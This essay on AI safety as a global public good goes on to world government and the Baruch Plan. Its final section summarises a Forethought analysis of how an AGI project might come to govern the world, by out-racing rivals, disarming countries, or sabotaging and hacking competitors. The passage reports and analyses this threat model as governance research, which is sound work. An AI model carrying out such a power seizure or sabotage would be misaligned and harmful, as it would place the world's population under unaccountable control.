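If measures to reduce AI's existential risk could work, a large country might have reason to pay for them by itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. The result depends on the spending being effective. Much of the obstacle may be that governments are slow to see that they have good reason to pay, as they were with smallpox.

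### Nine goods compared

People have called many things in AI public goods. The table classifies nine of them, and the last column shows whether the main problem for each is coordination or distribution.

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good | Aggregation rule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a catastrophe that crosses borders | No | No | Public | Mostly weakest link | Coordination |
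| Published safety methods | No | No | Public | Best shot for breakthroughs, sum for routine work | Coordination |
| Test results and incident reports | No | Yes, until published | Club, then public | Sum, but one missing report can matter a lot | Coordination |
| Open technical standards | No | No | Public | Threshold | Coordination |
| Open model weights | No | No, once released | Public | Best shot | Both |
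| Paid access to frontier models | Only when capacity is short | Yes | Club | Best shot, for customers only | Distribution |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private | None: users divide the total | Distribution |
| AI-made scientific results | No | Yes, by secrecy or patents | Club, then public | Best shot | Both |
| Income from AI | Yes | Yes | Private | None: owners divide the total | Distribution |

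**Safety methods** could be funded through insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests. If a government made AI companies buy insurance from an insurer they jointly owned, they would in effect all be paying into a joint research programme. This could work within one country, where the government can compel companies to take part, but not between countries.

**Test results and incident reports** stay private until someone decides to share them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists risk evaluations, some verification methods and some risk-management standards among the areas where rivals could cooperate to mutual benefit. People are least likely to share a report when it would embarrass them, which may be when others need it most. Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret at the start of the epidemic, and within weeks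 the disease had spread around the world. Barrett points out that they had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

**Open technical standards** are often self-enforcing. Gibraltar began driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic from Spain, and no treaty was needed. A common format for reporting AI incidents could spread in the same way, since it becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. But a standard that requires companies to run months of costly tests has to be enforced, because a company that ignores it saves money whatever the others do.

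**Open model weights** are an AI model's learned numbers, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The best open model sets the level of capability available to everyone, and its developer cannot withdraw it, even from people who use it to do harm. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that governments make leading companies publish a small model derived from each large one. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model and transfer them to the large one. The proposal relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that private companies invest too little in ideas that others can copy.

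Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Leicht expects the gap to grow because developers of open models learn partly by studying the leading models, and companies are restricting access to those.

**Paid access to frontier models**, the most capable models at a given time, is a club good. The supplier can close an account at any time, but one customer's use leaves no less for others until the supplier runs short of computing power. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) places large language models between private and public goods and proposes an index to measure how public they are. A single score could hide the fact that someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it if the company changes its policy, while a subscriber may not be able to.

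Governments can also exclude people from AI. Blomquist and colleagues note that US moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". **Computing power** is even easier to withhold. It is also rival, unlike a model, because two users cannot run different jobs on the same chip at full speed.

Free riding isn't much of a problem for a club good. Sandler recommends clubs for some global goods because they can pay for themselves through charges, as the Suez Canal does. AI companies likewise have a commercial reason to build good models for paying customers. People lose out if they cannot pay or if export rules restrict their country's access.

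**AI-made scientific results** can help people far from where researchers produced them. Barrett cites an estimate that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in one year, nearly half of what they received in official aid. But the people who pay for research choose the problems. Around 2000, only 10% of the world's health research money went to the diseases that made up 90% of the burden and mainly affected the poor. AI could make research much cheaper without changing that imbalance. A company can also patent a drug that AI helped discover and charge as much as buyers will pay.

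**Income from AI** is a private good, since two people cannot spend the same dollar, but it may be the good whose distribution matters most. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, models the output of an economy with AGI as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can do any work people do. Because L and M are added together, machines can replace workers completely. Labour was scarce in the industrial age, and average returns to it rose to about 20 times subsistence level. In Korinek's model, labour is no longer scarce, so more of the income would go to whoever owns the machines. A country with few machines would have no automatic claim on that income.

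### Three difficulties with calling AI safety a public good

Blomquist and colleagues compare four international documents that apply the term "public good" to different things. The IDAIS statement from Venice applies it mainly to technical safety measures, and the Manhattan Declaration of September 2024 applies it to scientific knowledge. A Chinese working report applies it to the ability to govern AI, while the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* also includes institutions and infrastructure for development. Blomquist and colleagues think the term can help governments justify paying for safety and working together on it, but they see three difficulties.

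One worry about calling AI safety a public good is that it may dilute responsibility. If safety is everybody's job, the few companies and governments that control frontier development may treat it less as their own. This worry is strongest when people imagine safety as a sum to which every country adds a little. In the five-developer example, most of the risk came from one developer, and calling safety a public good gives no reason to spread the blame evenly. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give away the results.

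Another difficulty is that some safety work can also make AI more capable, and a government may not want to share those methods with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes some safety work as fairly separate from capability, including incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. It describes other work as closely tied to capability, such as making systems more reliable or getting AI to help supervise other AI. The paper adds that cooperation might reveal sensitive information about other technologies, or give a hostile participant an opportunity to do harm.

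Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive methods through trusted intermediaries, or publishing the principles and withholding the details. Either would turn part of a public good into a club good. That may be reasonable if all the leading developers are in the club. If one is outside it, the others could end up withholding a safety method from the developer whose mistakes they have most reason to fear.

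The third difficulty is fairness to developing countries. Safety requirements could slow their use of AI, even though these countries did little to create the most serious risks. Similar fears that climate rules would slow industrial growth led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the 1992 climate convention. Blomquist and colleagues reject the reply that future abundance from safe AI will make up for any delay, because countries without a say now could miss both the early benefits and the chance to shape the rules. A rule that applied only to companies building frontier models may be easier to defend, since it would cost most poor countries little directly, though it might raise the price of the models they buy or delay their access to them.

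The paper favours building up from national and regional rules. Nuclear safety developed this way, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. This approach works when countries can survive their early accidents and learn from them. It is much less reassuring when the first accident could be a global catastrophe, and the paper warns that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder.

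### Whether "public good" is just praise

People sometimes call something a public good because they approve of it and want others to fund it. Blomquist and colleagues include "beneficial AI systems" in their list of possible global public goods, and describe them as nonexcludable partly because basic benefits are "available to all". That is a hope about how companies and governments will behave, since at present a company can refuse to serve a customer and a government can ban exports.

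The UN's term "digital public goods" can mislead in a similar way. A model that anyone can download for free meets the economic test for a public good, but it may not meet the standard for digital public goods that Stinckwich and colleagues describe.

The objection fails against some uses of the term. A published safety method is nonrival and hard to withhold whether or not anyone approves of it. The theory also predicts that developers will spend too little on such methods, and this prediction could turn out to be false. Mengesha (2026) makes a similar prediction about preparing for AI failures.

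People can also use the term to propose that something should become public. This is legitimate, since a company could publish a model it now sells, or a government could buy access for everyone. But the proposal needs someone to pay for it and a way to get the good to the people it is meant for.

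## The case for a world government and the obstacles to one

Separate states supply too little of a global public good because each can leave the work to the others. A world government could tax them all, as a national government taxes its citizens, and no state could opt out. Most people who have proposed a world government wanted to end war. Economists came to the idea later, while studying which level of government should pay for what.

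### The economic case

Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, proposed dividing work among levels of government so that the people who benefit from a good are the same people who pay for it and decide on it. Suppose a town builds a sewage works that also cleans the river for three towns downstream. If the town pays alone, it will count only its own benefit and build one that is too small. If the national government pays, people hundreds of miles away will pay for a river they never use, and the four towns may ask for more than the job is worth. A river authority that taxes only the four towns avoids both problems.

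For a good that benefits everyone on Earth, the matching area is the world. In the ten-state example, a body that taxed all ten states would count the benefit to all of them, so it would supply the full 100 units of research. Because it would include every state, it would not need to penalize outsiders.

Olson's rule supports something less than a complete world government, though. Rivers, roads and the climate benefit different areas, so the rule implies many overlapping authorities, with a world body for global goods only. That body would have to find out how much to supply. Under Samuelson's condition, it would add up what a unit is worth to each country, but a country that expected its tax bill to depend on its answer would understate that value. National governments face the same problem with their citizens and mostly tax them by income instead.

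### The security case

The older argument for a world government is that it could settle disputes between states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) cites Dante, who argued in the early fourteenth century that when two equal rulers disagree, only a third with authority over both can judge between them. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes used similar reasoning to explain why individuals submit to a state. But he did not think states needed a ruler above them, because a country at odds with its neighbours can still protect its own people's work and trade. Rivalry between states therefore does not make life unbearable, as having no state would.

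Nuclear weapons make that exception harder to defend. In the 1990s the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that these weapons leave states about as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, which gives states the same reason to accept a common power. Albert Einstein had already called in 1946 for a world government that would judge disputes between nations and have sole control of offensive weapons.

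The strongest form of this argument holds even if no government is reckless. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Arms control that halved the yearly risk would still leave a 39% chance. On this view, states have to end their military competition, because managing it well only delays a war.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a world government would bring the yearly risk close to zero. Wars between states would become civil wars, and a civil war over the world's only nuclear arsenal could be as bad as any war it replaced. The United States had a federal government in 1861, and more than 600,000 people still died in its civil war.

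### Founding one by agreement

Under the consent rule, states would have to agree to give up their right to refuse. A government that signs an ordinary treaty can estimate the burden and usually withdraw later, but joining a world state would mean accepting future decisions by majorities it might not belong to.

States would also have a reason to hold out. In the ten-state example, a state that stays outside a union of the other nine gets 81.5, compared with 50 if it joins. The nine would gain 8.5 each if it joined, so they could each give up 3.5 to compensate it for the 31.5 it would lose and still gain 5. But then every state would want to be the tenth, so that it would be the one compensated.

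Jean-Jacques Rousseau understood this in 1756, when he commented on a plan by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre for a European federation whose members would jointly make war on any state that defied its congress. Rousseau thought that if the federation existed for a single day it would last forever, because rulers would see how much they gained. But he also thought that rulers would never create it voluntarily, and that the revolution needed to create it might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

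The best reply is that some federations have formed by agreement. The US Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when its convention ratified by two votes after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with the state. The Montreal Protocol later also combined a ratification threshold with trade restrictions. But the thirteen states shared a language, had just fought a war together and already had a weak central government. In the mid-twentieth century, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought the world had far less cohesion than that, and that a world government created without it would have to rule by force.

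The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state will come about whether or not anyone sets out to create one. People and groups want others to recognize them as equals, and they fight when others refuse. As war becomes more destructive and larger states become possible, Wendt expects this struggle to lead states to settle disputes peacefully, defend one another against attack and finally accept binding decisions about the use of force. He expects great powers to resist longest, but to find it harder to ignore the demands of others as small states and groups such as al-Qaeda gain the means to hurt them.

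Wendt's argument that a world government is "inevitable" is the most ambitious of those that led *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) to describe the subject as returning to mainstream scholarship. It explains well why pressure for a common authority might grow, but it is much less convincing about why nothing could stop the process. A few large powers might deter one another indefinitely, or destroy one another first. The theory is also hard to test, because its supporters can explain any delay by saying that the process is unfinished.

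### Enforcing the law on nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If they kept them, a world government could not safely force them to obey its orders. If they gave them up, the government would need enough force to stop anyone from rebuilding them. The nine would have to disarm before they knew how it would use that force, so each would want to disarm last.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, while the United States was the only nuclear power, generals, journalists and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, generally a pacifist, called for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. Trying to disarm a nuclear power by force today would probably start the war that a world government was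 supposed to prevent.

Defenders reply that governments usually enforce the law through courts, which fine companies or jail officials, rather than by fighting their own provinces. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that a federation that could give orders only to its member states would have to choose between inaction and war when one disobeyed, so it should be able to act on individuals directly. A world court could likewise prosecute the people who built a forbidden weapon.

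Prosecuting individuals works only if somebody can arrest them. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. The next year Mongolia, a member of the court, hosted him and did not arrest him. Trade penalties might be more effective against a powerful state, but countries can impose those without a world government, through a club like the one Nordhaus proposed.

### How much people disagree

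Even if founding a world government were easy, it might be too large. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, model the size of countries as a trade-off. In a large country more taxpayers share the cost of public goods, but more people have to live with laws and policies they dislike. A simple version of the idea is

cost per member = F/N + aN

F is the fixed cost of the public goods, N is the number of members who share it, and a measures how fast disagreement grows as members join. As N rises, each member's share of the fixed cost, F/N, falls and the disagreement term, aN, rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at N = √(F/a).

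Let the members be equal states, with F = 16 and a = 1.

| States in the union | Share of the fixed cost | Cost of disagreement | Total for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |

The best union has four states. A union of all ten is better than ten separate states but worse than a union of four or even two. For ten to be the best number, the fixed cost would have to rise to 100, or *a* would have to fall to 0.16.

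The formula leaves out benefits to outsiders, a serious omission for global public goods. If four states pay to prevent a catastrophe, the other six benefit without paying. In *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, a survey of this research, Spolaore (2022) notes that a larger union can take such spillovers into account, which would raise the best size for a union.

F and a also differ from one good to another. Hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe, so disagreement about whether to prevent one should be mild, though people may argue about the cost. People disagree far more about which political or religious opinions an AI system should be willing to express. The best size for an authority that prevents catastrophes could therefore be the whole world, while the best size for one that decides which opinions AI systems express could be a single country or smaller. A world government with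 general powers would have to handle both.

Spolaore reports that the advantages of being a large country change over time. Freer trade makes small countries more viable, because their companies no longer depend on the home market, while military threats make large countries more attractive. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would lack one of the main reasons people accept rule from a distant capital.

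A world government could try to compensate the regions that most disliked its policies. Such payments are rare, partly because they may have to go from poor regions to rich ones. Spolaore cites research on mergers of Japanese municipalities which found that the central government could, in principle, have raised welfare by paying richer municipalities to merge. Asking poor countries to pay rich ones to join a world state would be even harder.

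The philosopher Michael Walzer objects that some cultures and orthodox religions survive only with a degree of separation that a global state would not allow. The political theorist Nancy Kokaz replies that global capitalism is already weakening local communities, and that only a global state might be strong enough to protect them. Either could be right, depending on what powers the state had.

Rodrik (2019), in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, asks which policies need global rules. Almost every policy has effects abroad. Speed limits change the demand for oil, and schools change what a country exports. Rodrik therefore thinks spillovers alone do not justify global rules. He accepts two justifications, which are global public goods and "beggar-thy-neighbor" policies, by which a country gains only at others' expense and leaves the world as a whole poorer. A country with a near-monopoly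 on a rare metal does this when it restricts exports to push up the price.

Rodrik sees little need for global rules on most economic policies, because good policy already benefits the country that adopts it. A country that regulates its banks badly is usually the first to suffer when they fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators misjudged their own country's interests, and Rodrik doubts that caring more about the rest of the world would have helped. He also warns that global rule-making gives large companies another place to lobby. Drug companies spend more than any other industry on lobbying over US trade policy, and they have sought stricter patent rules through trade agreements. Rodrik would limit most international rules to how countries reach decisions, for example by requiring them to publish evidence and hear from the people affected.

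This is a persuasive case against a world government with wide economic powers, but not against one that deals only with global public goods, since Rodrik calls the argument for global rules there "impeccable". He also mentions that some countries, such as tax havens, would lose from a rule that benefits the world. They have no reason to sign a treaty, and paying them to sign is difficult, so an authority that could compel them would achieve what voluntary agreements probably cannot.

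### Votes and taxes

A government that can tax people has to give them some say. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as many votes as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 smallest members make up a two-thirds majority but have only about 8% of the world's population.

Voting by population would create a different imbalance. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have just over half of the world's people. Americans would have about 4% of the votes but pay tax on roughly a quarter of the world's income, and they might reasonably expect the other 96% to vote for higher taxes on them. It is also unclear who would cast the votes of people whose governments do not hold free elections.

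The European Union (EU) combines the two methods. Most of its laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. If a world government used the same rules, India and China, which together have about 35% of the world's population, could block almost any proposal with the help of two other countries.

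The UN is far from being a government, both in how much it spends and in how it raises money. Its regular budget for 2025 was about $3.7 billion, and peacekeeping cost about another $5.6 billion a year. Together they come to little more than $1 for each person in the world. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or roughly $20,000 for each American. The UN cannot tax anyone. It bills its members, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. A world tax of 1% of income would raise more than a hundred times these two UN budgets combined.

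The political theorist Luis Cabrera defends world government on the grounds that national governments answer only to their own citizens, so people elsewhere have no vote on decisions that may harm them. He would build democratic institutions above the state gradually, somewhat as the EU has done. An imperfect way of counting everybody's vote may well be fairer than ignoring most of them. But after decades of integration among fairly similar countries, the EU's budget is still only about 1% of its members' combined income, which suggests the process would be slow.

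### Tyranny with nowhere to flee

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of free republics instead, though he still regarded a world republic as the ideal. In 1999, John Rawls followed Kant in predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war.

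Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, favours open borders and dislikes nationalism. His main objection to a world government is that people could not escape its tyranny by emigrating, as they sometimes can under a national government. Rival states have also helped to end tyrannies, by defeating Nazi Germany in war and by showing people in the Soviet bloc that others lived better, but a world tyranny would have no rivals.

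Somin draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that world government and new technology could together make totalitarian rule far more durable. Caplan notes that such regimes have tended to soften when a leader died, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Better surveillance would make it easier to find opponents, and medicine that prolonged rulers' lives would delay succession. Under a world government, the next generation of leaders would also have less reason to change course, because there would be no freer country to compare their own with.

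Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says this makes a 37% chance over a century. The correct figure is 63%, because 37% is the chance that it stays democratic. The argument about nuclear war uses the same calculation, so pointing out that small risks add up doesn't settle the question for either side. The answer depends on how large the yearly risks are and whether humanity could recover. Some countries might be able to rebuild after a nuclear war, while a world tyranny might leave everyone alive but last for centuries. Somin guesses that, even if a world government were founded, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

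Defenders also question how much freedom the present system protects. Few people living under dictatorships can move to a freer country, because other governments restrict immigration. Somin concedes that a world government might remove some of those barriers. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, rejects the idea that a world government has to bring tyranny and thinks it may be more plausible and desirable than people assume. These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it, because a badly governed world could not recover with outside help as a badly governed country can.

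### A world government with only a few powers

Many supporters of world government have wanted it to have far fewer powers than a national government. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation with powers to control armaments. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give world bodies final authority over some matters and states final authority over others. Even Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. Countries could also keep their own armies, as long as they accepted binding decisions about using them.

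A narrow government would avoid most of the disagreement that Alesina and Spolaore describe, and it would come close to Olson's rule. It would need little money and have fewer ways to oppress people. Somin doubts that it would stay narrow, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. Even controlling weapons would take considerable power, because an authority that did it properly would have to inspect secret sites and overrule national armies.

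Deudney has since given up on a world state and now favours arrangements in which states restrain one another without a ruler above them. Somin thinks a few major powers could deal with most global problems, since each would know the arrangement would collapse if it failed to do its part. In the ten-state example, however, even a coalition of four falls apart, because the others would keep contributing something after one left. Somin's argument works better for problems that a few countries can solve almost entirely by themselves.

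### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a world government for atomic energy. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson had asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to control the technology. They concluded that inspection would not be enough as long as states ran their own dangerous plants. They recommended that an international authority own the uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

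Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly to please Congress, changed the plan and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gave an International Atomic Development Authority powers that no international body had ever held:

| Activity | What the Authority would do |
|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | Survey world supplies and bring them under its control |
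| Making material for bombs in dangerous quantities | Manage the plants and own what they produced |
| Research on atomic explosives | Carry it out alone |
| Research reactors, medical uses and some power generation | License and inspect them |

Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once that something was wrong, without having to work out what the operator intended. The Authority would also have promoted peaceful uses and leased safer materials to countries that wanted them, distributing benefits as well as preventing harm.

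Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch said none of them should be able to use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

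The veto may have mattered less than either side believed. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war. A Security Council vote could not have made a war with the Soviet Union easier to win.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone had built a system to detect cheating. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its research long before that. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that these were the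 Soviets' only two bargaining cards, and that the plan asked them to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which would have left the veto in place. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and there is no sign that he was willing to stop it.

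On December 31, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the ten votes achieved nothing. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the discussions ended in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

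Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. By mid-1946 the US government had largely lost hope of agreement, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, did not think Soviet industry could match it. A Soviet adviser expected any international authority to be American in practice, which was a reasonable fear given how many UN members were American allies.

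The most serious difficulty was inspection. Through any inspections thorough enough to assure them that the Soviets had no secret bomb programme, the Americans would also have learned where to aim an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have solved this. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world or two powers of roughly equal strength.

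In some ways, conditions in 1946 were unusually good for international control of nuclear weapons. The bomb had destroyed two cities, the public was tired of war, and the only country that had the weapon had officially offered to give it up. The proposed authority covered a single technology, so the talks failed before anyone had to settle how a world government would raise taxes or count votes. But this is only one case, from the start of the Cold War, and we can't tell from it whether two less hostile powers would have done better.

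Zaidi and Dafoe see reasons why AI could be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, it already has uses throughout the economy, and outsiders can't check on it as easily as on a nuclear test. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little, but there may be no point at which further advances in AI add little. Other differences could make control easier. Today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their economic systems are less opposed.

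Zaidi and Dafoe also find it somewhat encouraging that the fear of atomic war turned a plan that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. The IAEA, which followed in 1957, was much weaker and left mines, reactors and bombs under national control.

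## Whether an AI project could become a world government

Baruch's plan needed the consent of every great power, and the Soviet Union refused. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought 2026; also posted to a forum as MacAskill and Hadshar 2026) argues that a project that built AGI before anyone else could end up governing the world even if no state had agreed to obey it. The project could then stop dangerous AI development everywhere and pay for public goods without worrying about free riders. Whether everyone benefited would depend on who controlled it.

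### How it could happen

The argument starts with the documents, known as constitutions or model specifications, in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. If researchers learn to make AGI follow such a document reliably, the people who control the document will control the AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to keep the final say, including over changes to the document and over any later systems the project builds.

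AGI could also do AI research, so each generation of systems might speed up the design of the next. If this "intelligence explosion" were large enough, the project would soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, or disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from catching up. Forethought admits that this is speculative.

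Other powers would also have to fail to stop the project in time. A company is the easiest to stop, because its own government can take it over. No higher authority can take over a government's project, but foreign countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making advanced chips until it shared its model. A group of governments would be the hardest to stop, since it would have more military power, fewer enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain.

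This argument relies mostly on the intelligence explosion. The project's lead would depend on how fast the explosion was, how long it lasted and how much the project could do without outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar consider some intelligence explosion fairly likely, but say only that they can't rule out one that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. They also allow for a future in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors catch up and governments cope.

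The faster AI improves, the larger the lead in ability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose a project is four months ahead of its nearest rival, about the gap that Leicht reports between the best closed and open models. If the amount of useful work each project's AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 1.3 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's can do 16 times as much. But in the monthly case, a rival only one month behind could still do half as much as the leader, so even a very fast explosion might not produce a single winner. To become one, the leader would have to use its brief advantage to cripple the others.

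Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay with a similar outlook, predicted that the large economic and social effects would take decades. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests on newer models.

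Bottlenecks would hold back some uses of AI much more than others. Automating the economy would mean changing how millions of firms work, and building an army of robots would require factories and raw materials, but breaking into a rival's computers would require none of this. The objection is therefore strong against a project that tries to take over the economy within months, but weaker against one that sabotages its competitors.

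### Who should run the project

MacAskill and Hadshar also ask what would make such a government less dangerous. They hold their recommendations weakly, arguing only that each feature they recommend becomes more desirable if the project might end up governing the world. Other considerations could still outweigh this one.

They would rather have a government in charge than a company. A company's AGI would probably obey its chief executive or its board, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power over the world would belong to the company's largest shareholders. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and more experience of limiting power. They also expect that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without allies. In a footnote, they concede that government leadership could make things worse,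 because governments face fewer checks than companies and might be less competent at keeping AI under control.

They prefer several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In a simple model, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If n leaders would have to cooperate to succeed, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries. This assumes that each leader's choice is independent of the others'. If there were also a 2% chance of an event, such as a war scare, that led all four to try at once, the total risk would be a little over 2%, more than ten times as high.

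A coalition is also more likely to become a world government, because outsiders would find it harder to stop. Suppose the chance of becoming one is 20% for a project run by one government and 40% for a project run by four. With one government, the chance of a world autocracy is 20% × 20%, or 4%. With four independent governments, it is 40% × 0.16%, or less than 0.1%. But adding governments reduces the risk only if they can stop the strongest one. If that government can act alone, the chance is 40% × 20%, or 8%, twice the chance with one government.

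### Counting votes

The coalition MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind would contain only democracies. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a worldwide democracy, and they fear that if others insisted on one, the country might go ahead alone. They also argue that a coalition would capture most of the gain in moral diversity. Replacing one ruler with 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions of people to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold.

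This is a strange way to measure representation. By this measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten is as large an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion. It may be a reasonable way to estimate the range of moral views a government would consider, which is how the paper uses it, but it gives almost no weight to the people left out.

They name eight likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together these countries have about 750 million people. The two simplest voting rules would divide power among them very differently.

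| Member | Share with one vote per state | Share with one vote per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.5% | 45% |
| Japan | 12.5% | 16% |
| Netherlands | 12.5% | 2% |

With one vote per state, a Dutch citizen would have about 19 times the voting power of an American. Forethought says that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Among UN members the number is closer to 60, because a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to have that much.

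One vote per person has a different problem. After AGI, countries might be able to increase their populations very quickly, with digital citizens or children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. If the Netherlands doubled its population every year while the other seven stayed the same, it would have a majority after six years. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore give each country a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. They admit that these shares could become badly out of proportion over time.

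Fixing the shares would not stop the same thing from happening inside a country. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's post, pointed out that the faction that grew fastest could take over a democracy and so control that country's votes. No existing voting system is an obvious alternative. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* finds all the major ones unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests.

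MacAskill and Hadshar would make the first charter temporary because they think people will design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, also began with a temporary charter. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology and money to build a network alone. It involved other countries largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, but it also needed them to build or accept ground stations. It negotiated first with a small group (European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia), and they signed interim terms in 1964.

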